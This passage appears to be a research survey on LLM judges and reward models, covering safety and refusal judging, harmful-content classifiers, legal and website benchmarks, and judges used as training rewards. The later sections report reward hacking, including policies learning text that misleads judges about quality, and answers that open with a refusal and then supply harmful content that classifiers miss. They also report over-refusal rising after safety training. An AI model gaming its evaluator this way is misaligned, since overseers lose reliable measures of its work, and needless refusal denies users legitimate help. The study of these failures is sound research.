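Two other Zephyr models, alpha and beta, allow a cleaner test of the effect of training data because, according to Lambert and colleagues, they differ only in how the developers filtered one preference dataset. Alpha, the earlier version, scored 74.3 on Safety and beta scored 61.0, a difference the researchers link to the removal of refusals. All of the loss was on requests that a model should refuse. Accuracy on dangerous requests fell from 48 to 30 per cent, while accuracy on harmless XSTest requests rose slightly, from 96.8 to 97.6 per cent.

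Prompted judges also differ in whether they tend to favour answering or refusing. Llama-3-70B was right on 97.2 per cent of the harmless requests, ten points more than ArmoRM, but on only 46 to 68 per cent of the pairs in the other subsets. Claude 3 Opus was more cautious, with 78.0 per cent on the harmless requests and 75.0 or more on the rest. ArmoRM's 23-point lead over Llama-3-70B in the category score comes entirely from requests where Llama too often favoured an answer over a refusal, so it does not show that prompting is generally weak on safety.

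### One request under two policies

Suppose a user writes, "An unknown number keeps calling me. How can I find out who owns it?" Answer A declines to help identify a private person and suggests blocking the number. Answer B explains how reverse phone directories work and mentions that the phone company can act on nuisance calls.

One developer might prohibit any help with identifying private individuals, because some people who ask are stalkers. Under that policy, A is the better answer. Another developer might allow lawful searches unless the user shows signs of wanting to harass someone, which makes B better. The two developers can agree on every fact about the answers and still give them opposite labels.

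A scalar model learns whichever policy produced its labels. If it scores A at 1.5 and B at −0.5, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference of 2 into a probability of 0.88 that A is better. If the label also favours A, the loss is 0.13 and training changes the scores little. If the label favours B, the loss is 2.13 and training shifts the scores strongly in B's favour. After enough pairs labelled this way, the model's scores will follow the second developer's policy, even if nobody has written that policy down.

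A prompted judge has to infer the safety policy unless its prompt states one, so some of its "errors" will be disagreements about what should be allowed. An accuracy score can't separate these from failures to detect harmful content.

### Putting the policy in the prompt

Prompted judges have the most trouble with the Do-Not-Answer subset. With the MT-Bench prompt, GPT-4o scores 72.1 per cent, Qwen2.5-72B 52.9 and GPT-4o-mini 49.3, compared with 79.4 for ArmoRM. Training doesn't guarantee a high score either. FsfairX, which like ArmoRM is a scalar reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, scores 61.8, and the fine-tuned judge Prometheus 2 8x7B scores 60.3.

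Gupta and colleagues ran several prompted models with three prompts, and the results on Do-Not-Answer vary a good deal:

| Judge | Verdict only | MT-Bench prompt | Criteria written by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.1 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4 | 61.8 | 68.6 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 49.3 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.1 | 61.7 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | – | 52.9 | 59.6 |
| Phi-4 | – | 62.5 | 72.1 |

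Under the verdict-only prompt, the judge must choose the output that better follows the instruction and ignore everything else. Taken literally, that rules out preferring a refusal, so the low scores in the first column are unsurprising. The MT-Bench prompt lists qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth without mentioning harm, but requires a short explanation before the verdict. For the last column, the model first wrote criteria for the request, with instructions to favour honest, helpful and harmless answers.

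Summing the subset scores gives 669 correct pairs out of 740 for GPT-4o with the MT-Bench prompt and 670 for ArmoRM. ArmoRM's total is 90.5 per cent, and its published category score of 92.2 apparently weights the subsets differently. GPT-4o gets 22 fewer pairs right than ArmoRM on requests that call for a refusal and 21 more on harmless ones. With its own criteria, GPT-4o gets about 677 right. By this count, the best prompted model of 2024 had no overall deficit in judging refusals, as long as its prompt didn't steer it towards compliance.

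Mentioning harm seems mainly to have made some other models favor refusals more often, whether or not the request was harmful. When Phi-4 wrote its own criteria, it judged 13 more pairs correctly on Do-Not-Answer but 10 fewer on the harmless XSTest requests. GPT-4 gained about four and lost nine.

None of these prompts states when a model should refuse, so they test a written policy only indirectly. The guidance that Yue and colleagues developed for RewardBench 2 is closer to a direct test because it states the labellers' convention. It raised prompted Qwen3-8B's Safety score almost to that of the scalar reward model that Skywork trained from the same base.

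### Recognising harmful text

Deciding whether a text is harmful also depends on a convention, but usually a less disputed one. Huang and colleagues tested judges on this task with two datasets. In SALAD-Bench, the judge picks the safer of two answers. In ToxicChat, it grades one text at a time, and a cut-off determines whether the text is labelled toxic.

| Judge | SALAD-Bench, accuracy | ToxicChat, accuracy | ToxicChat, F1 |
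|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 98.8 | 94.5 | 82.8 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 95.5 | 95.1 | 80.8 |
| Auto-J 13B | 86.9 | 87.4 | 52.2 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.5 | – | – |
| PandaLM 7B | 57.0 | – | – |
| Prometheus 7B | – | 77.1 | 58.1 |

The prompted models lead by a wide margin, even though Huang and colleagues searched for the cut-off that suited Auto-J and Prometheus best. F1 combines the share of a judge's toxic verdicts that are right with the share of toxic texts it finds. If most texts are harmless, F1 is more useful than accuracy, because a judge that never flags anything can still have high accuracy. Auto-J's accuracy of 87.4 per cent and F1 of 52.2 suggest that it missed most of the toxic texts.

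On SALAD-Bench, GPT-4 has an F1 of only 65.6 despite an accuracy of 98.8. The researchers probably averaged F1 over three verdicts (first answer, second answer and tie) on data without ties. A judge with near-perfect accuracy would then get about two thirds of the maximum F1.

These results are evidence against early fine-tuned judges, but not against training in general. Prometheus was trained on many different rubrics, but it did better on ToxicChat (81.2 per cent) with its original prompt, which didn't mention toxicity, than with one that did. A fairer comparison for a prompted model is a *safety classifier*, a model trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. One example is Granite 3 Guardian, the filter that beat prompted Qwen in most of Guardian's own categories.

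### Classifiers beside a judge that reads its question

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compared two safety classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and the Allen Institute's WildGuard, with Jev, a commercial judge. Jev takes a written question, like a prompted model, but returns only a probability, such as 0.04 for "harmful". The question defines harmful content as content that meaningfully helps someone harm people, property or society, and includes an instruction to disregard any claims in the answer about its own safety. A user can change this definition without retraining anything.

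The researchers tested the three on 1,609 human-labelled answers, 267 of them harmful. They also looked at how each would do as the first judge in a cascade like CascadedEval, if it passed the 19.4 per cent of cases it was least certain about to a stronger judge.

| Judge | F1 | Calibration error | Harmful answers passed with confidence | Harmless answers flagged with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
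| Jev | 0.768 | 0.014 | 30 | 0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.763 | 0.056 | 33 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.712 | 0.049 | 29 | 4 |

The answers come from WildGuardTest, a test set from the project that produced WildGuard. This gave WildGuard some advantage, but Jev matched it. Jev's main strength is calibration, meaning the probabilities it outputs are close to its real error rates.

Each of the three confidently passed 11 to 12 per cent of the harmful answers. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev missed, and WildGuard missed 16 of them. If their errors were independent, Jev and Llama Guard 3 would have shared about three misses. A second classifier would therefore catch fewer of Jev's mistakes than its overall accuracy suggests. Raising Jev's confidence threshold to 0.99 cut the confident misses to 1.9 per cent of the harmful answers, but sent 63 per cent of all answers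 to the stronger judge.

### Checking the judge before and during training

A policy in training may learn to write harmful answers of exactly the kind the judge misses. Lee and colleagues propose four checks:

1. Before training, fix the wording of the question and choose a confidence threshold. They took the lowest threshold at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95 per cent accurate on 100 labelled cases, which was 0.93. An answer with a 4 per cent probability of harm then passes unchecked, while one with 30 per cent is uncertain.
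2. Run the judge on human-labelled answers to see which way it errs, and repeat this whenever its provider releases a new version. A newer Jev made 29 confident misses instead of 30, and rescoring all 4,324 test items cost 14 cents.
3. During training, have two other models look for harmful answers that the judge passed with confidence. These models don't affect the reward.
4. Have people label a sample of answers from the end of training.

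They applied the checks to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained with GRPO. On harmful prompts the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm, and on other prompts it was one minus Jev's probability that the answer was a refusal. Judging cost about $2 per run. At the price Li and colleagues give for GPT-6 Astra, judging each of a run's 76,800 answers once would have cost roughly $920.

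The third check should measure missed harm as a share of all replies to harmful prompts, rather than as a share of harmful answers. In the main Llama run, harmful answers fell from 10.3 to 3.0 per cent of these replies, according to Qwen3Guard, one of the two monitoring models. Harmful answers that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48 to 0.54 per cent of replies. As a share of harmful answers, they rose from about 14 to 18 per cent, because the harm Jev could detect fell faster than the harm it missed. This rise could be mistaken for a policy learning to evade its judge. The amount of missed harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, although in four of them the fall was small enough to be chance.

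The next table compares several rewards for training Llama, each in two runs. All figures are percentages. HarmBench measures how often a harmful request succeeds, and OR-Bench-Hard measures how often the model refuses safe requests that look dangerous. The win rate is how often another model prefers the trained model's general answers to those of the original Llama.

| Reward | HarmBench success | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | Win rate | Missed harm, early to late |
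|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 28.7 | 28.7 | 50 | – |
| Jev's probability | 4.0 / 15.3 | 25.6 / 15.7 | 23 / 34 | 1.5 to 0.5 / 1.7 to 1.3 |
| Jev's verdict, 0 or 1 | 16.3 / 16.7 | 9.0 / 24.0 | 28 / 34 | 2.4 to 3.9 / 2.0 to 3.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini's verdict, 0 or 1 | 6.0 / 7.7 | 29.7 / 31.5 | 25 / 33 | 1.7 to 2.7 / 2.2 to 2.6 |
| WildGuard's probability | 4.0 / 6.3 | 59.1 / 19.6 | 40 / 45 | 0.3 to 0.2 / 0.2 to 0.2 |
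| Jev's probability plus helpfulness | 1.7 / 3.3 | 42.8 / 22.9 | 59 / 53 | 1.3 to 0.5 / 1.4 to 0.5 |

Rounding Jev's probability to a yes-or-no verdict made the policy worse at avoiding missed harm. Answers with a 10 per cent and a 40 per cent probability of harm both earn the full reward after rounding, so training does not favour the safer one. Rounding also leaves GRPO with little to learn from, because GRPO needs answers to the same prompt to earn different rewards. On harmful prompts, all eight answers earned the same reward in 92 per cent of groups with the rounded verdict, and in 70 to 75 per cent with the probability. HarmBench alone would not have revealed the problem, because the rounded reward still lowered the attack success rate.

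Training with GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary prompted model, as the judge led to final HarmBench scores in the same range as Jev's, but the training was unstable. In one of its two runs, 73 per cent of HarmBench requests succeeded after 100 steps and 1.7 per cent after 200. GPT-4o-mini is a 2024 model and gave yes-or-no verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how a current prompted judge would do if it returned a probability.

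Missed harm rose in both runs when measured with the second monitoring model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, although WildGuard's figures in the table look good. In one run, the rise from 0.95 to 2.01 per cent was too large to be chance. Most of the missed answers began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard classified only 18 of 310 of them as unsafe. A classifier that gives too much weight to an opening apology will reward a policy for answering this way, so it helps to have two monitors that make different mistakes.

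Over-refusal remains a problem. Qwen2.5-7B refused 17.9 per cent of the OR-Bench-Hard requests before training on Jev's probability, and 47.8 per cent in one run and 76.9 per cent in the other afterwards. Adding Jev's rating of helpfulness to the reward made Llama's answers to general questions better than the original model's, but didn't reliably stop Llama from refusing safe requests.

### What people thought of the missed answers

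For the last check, two people labelled 200 answers from the end of two Llama runs. The sample included 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. Only 13.3 per cent of these 60 had a final human label of "harmful", so an automatic monitor can greatly overstate how much harm a judge misses.

Stronger prompted models were useful mainly where Jev was unsure. Among the 40 uncertain answers, GPT-4o-mini caught seven of the nine whose final label was harmful, but it also flagged 58.1 per cent of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, flagged 25.8 per cent of the harmless ones.

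Ten of Jev's confident passes were harmful according to the final label. GPT-4o-mini flagged none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only one. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that frontier models share Jev's blind spot, but the evidence is weak because the two annotators never both called any of the ten harmful. Where they disagreed, the final label followed one annotator chosen in advance. Their overall agreement was also low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models may have missed real harm, or they may have agreed with the other annotator.

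## Legal answers: judging where little preference data exists

It takes legal training to say which of two legal answers is better, so preference pairs about law are scarce and expensive. Most released judges learned from general chat, maths and code, and the fine-tuned judges of 2023 did badly outside their own training data. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LegalRewardBench*, tested whether newer judges can handle an unfamiliar field. (Hui Huang also led the 2024 study of the four fine-tuned judges.) The benchmark, released in October 2026, has 1,331 pairs of answers to questions about Chinese law, at five levels:

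| Level | Pairs | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 306 | Recite an article of a statute |
| Understanding | 228 | Put the events of a case in order |
| Analysis | 377 | Identify the issues in dispute |
| Decision | 296 | Predict a prison sentence |
| Writing | 124 | Draft an indictment |

### From rubric to verified pair

Every question came with a reference answer. The researchers collected answers from about 30 models and turned them into labelled pairs in four steps:

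1. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote a rubric for each question, based on the reference answer.
2. A formula scored the answers to three tasks, one on reciting statutes and two on predicting sentences. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the rest against the rubrics, from 0 to 100.
3. The researchers paired answers whose scores differed by at least 10 per cent, with the better one in the top half.
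4. Five master's students in law compared the answers in each pair. The researchers kept a pair only if the student agreed with the automatic scores.

In one case, a man kept running an unlicensed clinic after three official penalties, and the reference sentence is 16 months. The formula deducts a point from 100 for each month of error, so a prediction of 18 months scores 98 and one of 30 months scores 86. A model judging these two answers needs some idea of the sentences Chinese courts impose in order to prefer the first. The students' checks took 560 hours, or about 25 minutes per pair in the final benchmark.

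### Large prompted models and small trained ones

Huang and colleagues showed each pair to the generative judges in both orders and averaged the two results, so chance is 50 per cent.

| Judge | Kind | Knowledge | Understanding | Analysis | Decision | Writing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Prompted | 91.8 | 81.4 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 82.7 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Prompted | 93.0 | 78.7 | 88.1 | 73.0 | 81.9 | 83.7 |
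| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | Fine-tuned | 78.4 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 76.5 | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 77.1 | 70.6 | 84.1 | 79.7 | 72.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted | 76.5 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 70.6 | 75.7 |

Prompted models hold the top 14 places. But none of the nine trained judges has more than 8 billion parameters, while every open model in the top 14 has at least 30 billion. The ranking therefore mostly compares large prompted models with small trained ones, and can't show how a large trained judge would rank.

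The best scalar model trails Claude by 15 points on Knowledge but by only three on Analysis. We would expect this pattern if the small model's main weakness is that it has less knowledge of Chinese law.

### The same base model, prompted and trained

Several of the trained judges share a base with a prompted model in the study, which makes for a fairer comparison:

| Base model | Prompted | Trained judge | Kind | Score |
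|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Scalar | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4 | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Scalar | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4 | The Allen Institute's model | Scalar | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4 | Skywork's older model | Scalar | 67.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.2 | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Scalar | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8 | RM-R1 | Fine-tuned | 68.2 |

With 1,331 pairs, each score's margin of error is a little over two points, so most of these gaps are weak evidence on their own. But the trained judge is ahead in five of the six rows, even though none of these judges was built for law. Training general-purpose judges did not make them worse at judging legal answers, and it helped the weakest base model a great deal.

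The choice of base model usually matters more than training on preference pairs. Prompted Qwen3-8B beats prompted Llama-3.1-8B by eight points and the older Qwen2.5-7B by ten, while Skywork's 26 million curated pairs added two or three points to the 8-billion-parameter models. Prompted Qwen3-14B scores 77.8, almost the same as Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model. Newer models aren't always better. Qwen3.5-27B scores 75.7, no more than Qwen3-8B.

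Skywork's Llama-3.1 model has the same Knowledge score as the prompted Llama (68.3) and almost the same Understanding score, but it is seven points ahead on both Analysis and Decision. Training on general preference pairs may therefore teach a model to compare arguments, but it can't teach it Chinese statutes. Legal knowledge isn't enough either, since LegalOne-8B, a model specialised in law, scored 83.5 on Knowledge but only 54.8 on Writing, which is close to chance.

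### Did Gemini's help favour prompted judges?

Gemini graded the answers for 1,149 of the 1,331 pairs. The students could reject its choices but not reverse them, so the benchmark leaves out pairs where Gemini graded the worse answer higher. Other prompted models probably make some of the same mistakes, so including those pairs might have lowered their scores more than those of scalar models.

The Writing labels are the most doubtful. Those questions average more than 6,000 tokens, and the students saw Gemini's explanations of its scores. In a separate double-blind check, pairs of annotators agreed on 96 per cent of the Writing items, compared with 65 per cent on Analysis. Long drafts should be harder to compare than short answers, so the shared explanations may have produced some of that agreement.

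Three findings are evidence against a large bias. Gemini 3 Flash scored 83.0, behind two Claude models and GPT-5.5. Models that judged pairs containing their own answers chose those answers less often than they were labelled better. The ranking of judges was also almost the same as on LegalRewardBench (a rank correlation of 0.98) when Huang and colleagues used ten of them for best-of-4 sampling on two other Chinese legal benchmarks, which did not use Gemini's labels. Qwen3-4B wrote the answers and averaged 51.0 without a judge. The average rose to 54.3 when Claude Opus 4.5 chose the answer, 52.4 with Skywork's Qwen3 model and 51.9 with prompted Qwen3-8B. However, the samples had only 50 questions each, and many of the differences between judges were tiny.

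Relabelling with other models is a weaker check than the students' checks, which make the Chinese benchmark more trustworthy than one labelled by models alone. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, built a different benchmark, also called LegalRewardBench, from questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. A language model labelled its 1,220 pairs. When three other models labelled the answers too, the preference reversed in only 1.2 per cent of the pairs. But models can agree with one another and still disagree with lawyers. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that automatic grades on a Polish qualifying exam for members of a public appeals body differed substantially from the human examiners' grades. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its own benchmark, where a model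 calibrated to human scores labelled 39 of the 54 groups of tasks.

### Giving the judge a reference answer

Huang and colleagues got their largest consistent improvement by adding the reference answer to the prompt:

| Prompted judge | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 88.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 79.3 |
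| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 82.3 |

Qwen3-14B with a reference answer scores within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 without one. Adding a reference raised the first five judges' scores by an average of about nine points on Decision and seven on Knowledge. Given a reference sentence of 16 months, for example, a judge can compare predictions of 18 and 30 months by simple arithmetic. On Writing, the average gain was less than one point, and GPT-4o and Kimi both did worse with a reference.

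A likely reason is that there are many acceptable ways to draft an indictment. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that a reference helped judges when a question had a single answer but could mislead them when they assessed news summaries. Showing the judge the original article made its complaints about a summary more precise, but adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82 per cent of that gain. A judge can mistake a harmless difference from the reference for an error.

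The wording of the prompt also matters. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 open models on general tasks with human labels, using references written by GPT-4o. Average accuracy was 73.7 per cent with their prompt without a reference, 74.0 with an older prompt that included the reference but said little about how to use it, and 79.1 with a prompt that explicitly explained how to use the reference.

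A judge may also ignore a reference that contradicts what it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct references with wrong ones and asked judges to grade answers strictly against them. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent, but GPT-5's fell only from 97.6 to 95.3. This weakness could matter in law, because an amended statute may contradict the version a model learned.

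The gains on LegalRewardBench may be somewhat inflated because the judge receives the same reference answers that the annotators based their labeling rubrics on. The method also needs a reference answer, which exam questions have but a client's new problem usually doesn't.

Longer reasoning helped much less. Huang and colleagues tested five models with thinking mode on and off, or in comparable thinking and non-thinking versions. Thinking raised four models' scores by 0.6 to 1.7 points and lowered Qwen3-8B's by 0.9. Even without thinking, the prompt asked for a short explanation before the verdict, so this experiment compares long reasoning with short reasoning. Having the judge write its own rubric first changed four models' scores by little more than a point, but cut Kimi K2.5's from 80.7 to 71.8. According to the researchers, the rubrics tended to list general qualities such as clarity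 instead of the legal issues in the case.

### Training on 39,000 legal pairs

To test whether legal training data would help, Huang and colleagues made about 39,000 preference pairs, 33,000 from exam questions and 6,000 from LegalDelta, an existing collection. For each question, two models wrote six answers in total. GPT-5.2 graded them against a reference answer, and the best and worst became a pair. The researchers then trained scalar reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss and fine-tuned judges with GRPO.

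| Training | From Qwen3-8B | From Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompted) | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Scalar, 6,000 pairs | 68.4 | 73.0 |
| Scalar, 39,000 pairs | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| Fine-tuned, 6,000 pairs | 76.2 | 63.8 |
| Fine-tuned, 39,000 pairs | 79.0 | 70.8 |
| None, but with a reference answer | 82.3 | 71.1 |

The newer Qwen3-8B became a worse judge after scalar training on legal pairs. Skywork's scalar model, trained from the same base on general data, scored five points higher than the legal one, so pairs from the right field don't make up for fewer or poorer pairs. GRPO worked better than scalar training and produced a score of 79.0, slightly higher than any released trained judge in the study. It gained seven points on Understanding but lost two on Knowledge. Scalar training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by about seven points, more than the reference answer did.

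Huang and colleagues recommend prompting a strong general model and adding a reference where possible. This is sensible given these results, but they tested only one way of making legal pairs, and the choice of pairs can matter a great deal. In the Australian benchmark, a model should decline to answer if the documents it is given don't contain the answer. Refusals averaged about 11 tokens and real answers about 90, so length was a misleading clue. Franzone and colleagues trained Ministral-8B, a small open model, with DPO on legal and general pairs. Its accuracy rose from 59.3 to 66.0 per cent with the original legal pairs, and to 84.9 per cent after the researchers rewrote answers to make the lengths more similar.

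The 25.6-point gain is measured against an untrained model scored by the probability it assigns to each answer, so it does not show an advantage over prompting a model for a written verdict. The test pairs also had the same kind of rewriting as the training pairs. The training still carried over to US housing law, where accuracy rose from 54.2 to 70.4 per cent. On US bar exam questions it rose by only 4.3 points, which could be chance with 117 questions.

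### Websites: 20,000 votes from the right domain

Preference data is much easier to collect for websites, because ordinary users can say which site they prefer. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used votes from Arena, a company whose users compare two websites built from the same request by models whose names are hidden. They trained a scalar reward model from Qwen3.5-9B on 20,160 votes and tested it on 6,858 later votes.

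They also varied what the judges saw. Code can look correct even if the player in a game falls through the platforms, so an AI agent used each website for up to 30 actions, such as clicking and typing. The judge then received a recording along with the code. Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair in both orders, and the figures are average agreement with the human votes:

| What the judge saw | Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | Qwen3.5-9B, scalar |
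|---|---|---|
| Code | 65.6 | 69.7 |
| Code, screenshot and interaction | 69.1 | 70.8 |

The trained scalar model leads Gemini 3 Flash by about four points when both see only code, but by less than two when both see the interaction. (The paper's introduction gives the scalar model lower scores, 68.2 and 70.2, which would reduce the second lead to about one point.) Seeing the interaction raised Gemini's score by almost as much as the scalar model's lead on code alone, and required no votes. However, GPT-5.6 Luna, another prompted judge, gained nothing measurable from the recordings. The table shows that in-domain training let a small open model overtake Gemini 3 Flash, but the researchers didn't test a prompted Qwen3.5-9B, so we can't tell how much the training added.

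Interaction also helped with pass-or-fail requirements for websites. Prompted GPT-5.6 Sol recognised 71.1 per cent of unmet requirements when it could use the game and 63.0 per cent when it could only inspect the code.

Users in the test set spent an average of 230 seconds with the websites before voting. At that rate, the 20,160 training votes took nearly 1,300 hours, although people cast them while using Arena for their own projects. A law student's check took more than six times as long per pair, so a legal dataset of the same size would take about 8,500 hours of specialist work.

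Even after training, the scalar model needs a recording for every website it judges. Chi and colleagues tried random clicking as a cheaper substitute for the AI agent. Without access to the code, a scalar model trained and tested on random clicks scored 68.0 per cent, compared with 70.1 per cent for one that used the agent's recordings.

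## Using the judge as a training reward

A benchmark tests a judge on a fixed set of answers, but in training the policy's answers shift at every step toward whatever the judge rewards. If the judge overrates some kind of answer, the policy will produce more of it, and soon the judge will mostly be scoring answers it overrates. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The judge's scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

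Two judges with the same accuracy can have very different effects on the policy they train. Suppose each is wrong on 10 per cent of story pairs. One makes its mistakes at random, so they largely cancel out over thousands of updates. The other always prefers a story with a dramatic opening line, and is wrong only when the worse story has one. Its mistakes all push the policy towards dramatic openings, until most of the policy's stories have them and the verdicts hardly depend on anything else.

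### Creative writing and Reddit votes

Raychev and colleagues studied creative writing because no program can check whether a story is good. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They took 21,000 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit, each pair written for the same prompt, and treated the story with more votes as the better one.
2. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on these pairs. This model, the *reference evaluator*, stands in for human readers in the rest of the experiment. On 1,000 other pairs, it agreed with the votes 79 per cent of the time.
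3. The reference evaluator labelled about 21,800 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to predict its labels.
4. Each small judge trained a policy. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. Unless the two verdicts cancelled out, DPO made the preferred story more likely and the other less likely. The next pair then came from the updated policy, which makes this *online* DPO.

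Every ten steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts, and the reference evaluator compared them with stories from other stages and other runs. The researchers converted the wins into Elo ratings, as in chess. If one policy is rated $D$ points above another, its expected share of wins is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of comparisons, and a lead of 400 means winning 91 per cent. The table gives ratings for a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge:

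| Judge | Policy's peak rating | Rating at step 460 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once, prompted | 476 | – |
| Answers at once, fine-tuned | 961 | – |
| Reasons first, prompted | 542 | 542 |
| Reasons first, fine-tuned | 803 | 501 |

Among judges that answer at once, fine-tuning helped throughout the run. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge peaked 485 points higher than the one trained with the prompted judge, a gap that corresponds to winning 94 per cent of comparisons. The fine-tuned reasoning judge also did well at first, but the policy trained with it peaked at step 320 and then lost 300 points, while the judge's rating of that policy kept rising.

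By step 460, the policy trained with the prompted reasoning judge was slightly ahead of the one trained with the fine-tuned judge. Ten steps earlier it had been well behind, at 414 against 577, so the final order may be due to chance. However, the fine-tuned judge lost most of its advantage, even though it was far more accurate on fixed pairs (83.2 per cent, against 60.0 per cent for the prompted judge).

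Part of the gain from fine-tuning comes from the experimental design, because the same reference evaluator labelled the fine-tuned judges' training data and rated the policies. The prompted judges had no access to its preferences. JudgeLM had a similar advantage, since GPT-4 labelled both its training data and its test set.

In the experiment, a reasoning judge saved after 250 training steps trained a better policy than the same judge after 300 steps, even though its accuracy was lower (79.2 per cent against 82.3). Using a judge larger than the policy still helped. Among judges that answer immediately, going from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the 4-billion-parameter policy's peak by 231 points. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

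### Limits of the reference evaluator

Raychev and colleagues tested the reference evaluator's agreement with readers only on human-written stories. A policy in training writes different stories, and it may learn to write ones that score highly with the evaluator as well as the judge. In the run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size that answered immediately, 94 per cent of the stories the policy wrote at its peak began with the same line. The evaluator still rated them highly, but a reader who saw several of them would probably rate them lower.

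The evaluator is also a Qwen3 model that answers immediately, so it may favour policies trained by judges like itself. To check this, the researchers had a larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, each pairing one story from a policy trained by each kind of judge. It preferred the story from the policy trained by the judge that answered immediately in 42 pairs, about what chance would give. The finding that these judges trained better policies in seven of eight settings therefore may not hold for human readers. Even by the evaluator's ratings, the lead was clearly larger than the noise in only five settings, and that noise doesn't include variation between repeated training runs.

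The comparison also does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the judges that answer immediately were trained by ordinary fine-tuning and the reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning.

### Judges that learned from gpt-oss-120b

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. The reference evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open reasoning model, which graded answers to general requests from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 judges on these grades. Some judges learned to give only the grade, while others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers used the judges to train three small policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b graded the policies' answers.

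| Fine-tuned judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's grades for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, grade only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, grade only, given rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

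The agreement scores (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100) don't predict the outcome of training. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge that gave only grades, but the policies trained with it ended with much higher grades from gpt-oss-120b. Among judges that gave only grades, larger ones delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. An untrained Qwen3-4B prompted to reason and grade produced little improvement, although its own grades for the policies rose quickly.

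Liu and colleagues read the highly graded outputs and found that the policies had learned to write text that misleads a judge about its quality, often without doing what the user had asked. The judge's prompt already warned against such answers, and stronger warnings didn't help.

The method also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. One of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6 per cent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compared answers in pairs. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2 per cent. All the judges in the study led to reward hacking, but gpt-oss-120b could detect it in only some of the policies, and the researchers found the other cases by reading the policies' output.

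The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, which also failed when Liu and colleagues tried it. In each study, the most successful judges were those most like the reference evaluator. In one, both the evaluator and these judges answered without reasoning first. In the other, the evaluator reasoned, and the judges had learned to imitate its reasoning. This resemblance may explain part of each result. Neither study had people rate the policies' answers systematically, so neither shows which kind of judge trains policies whose answers people prefer.

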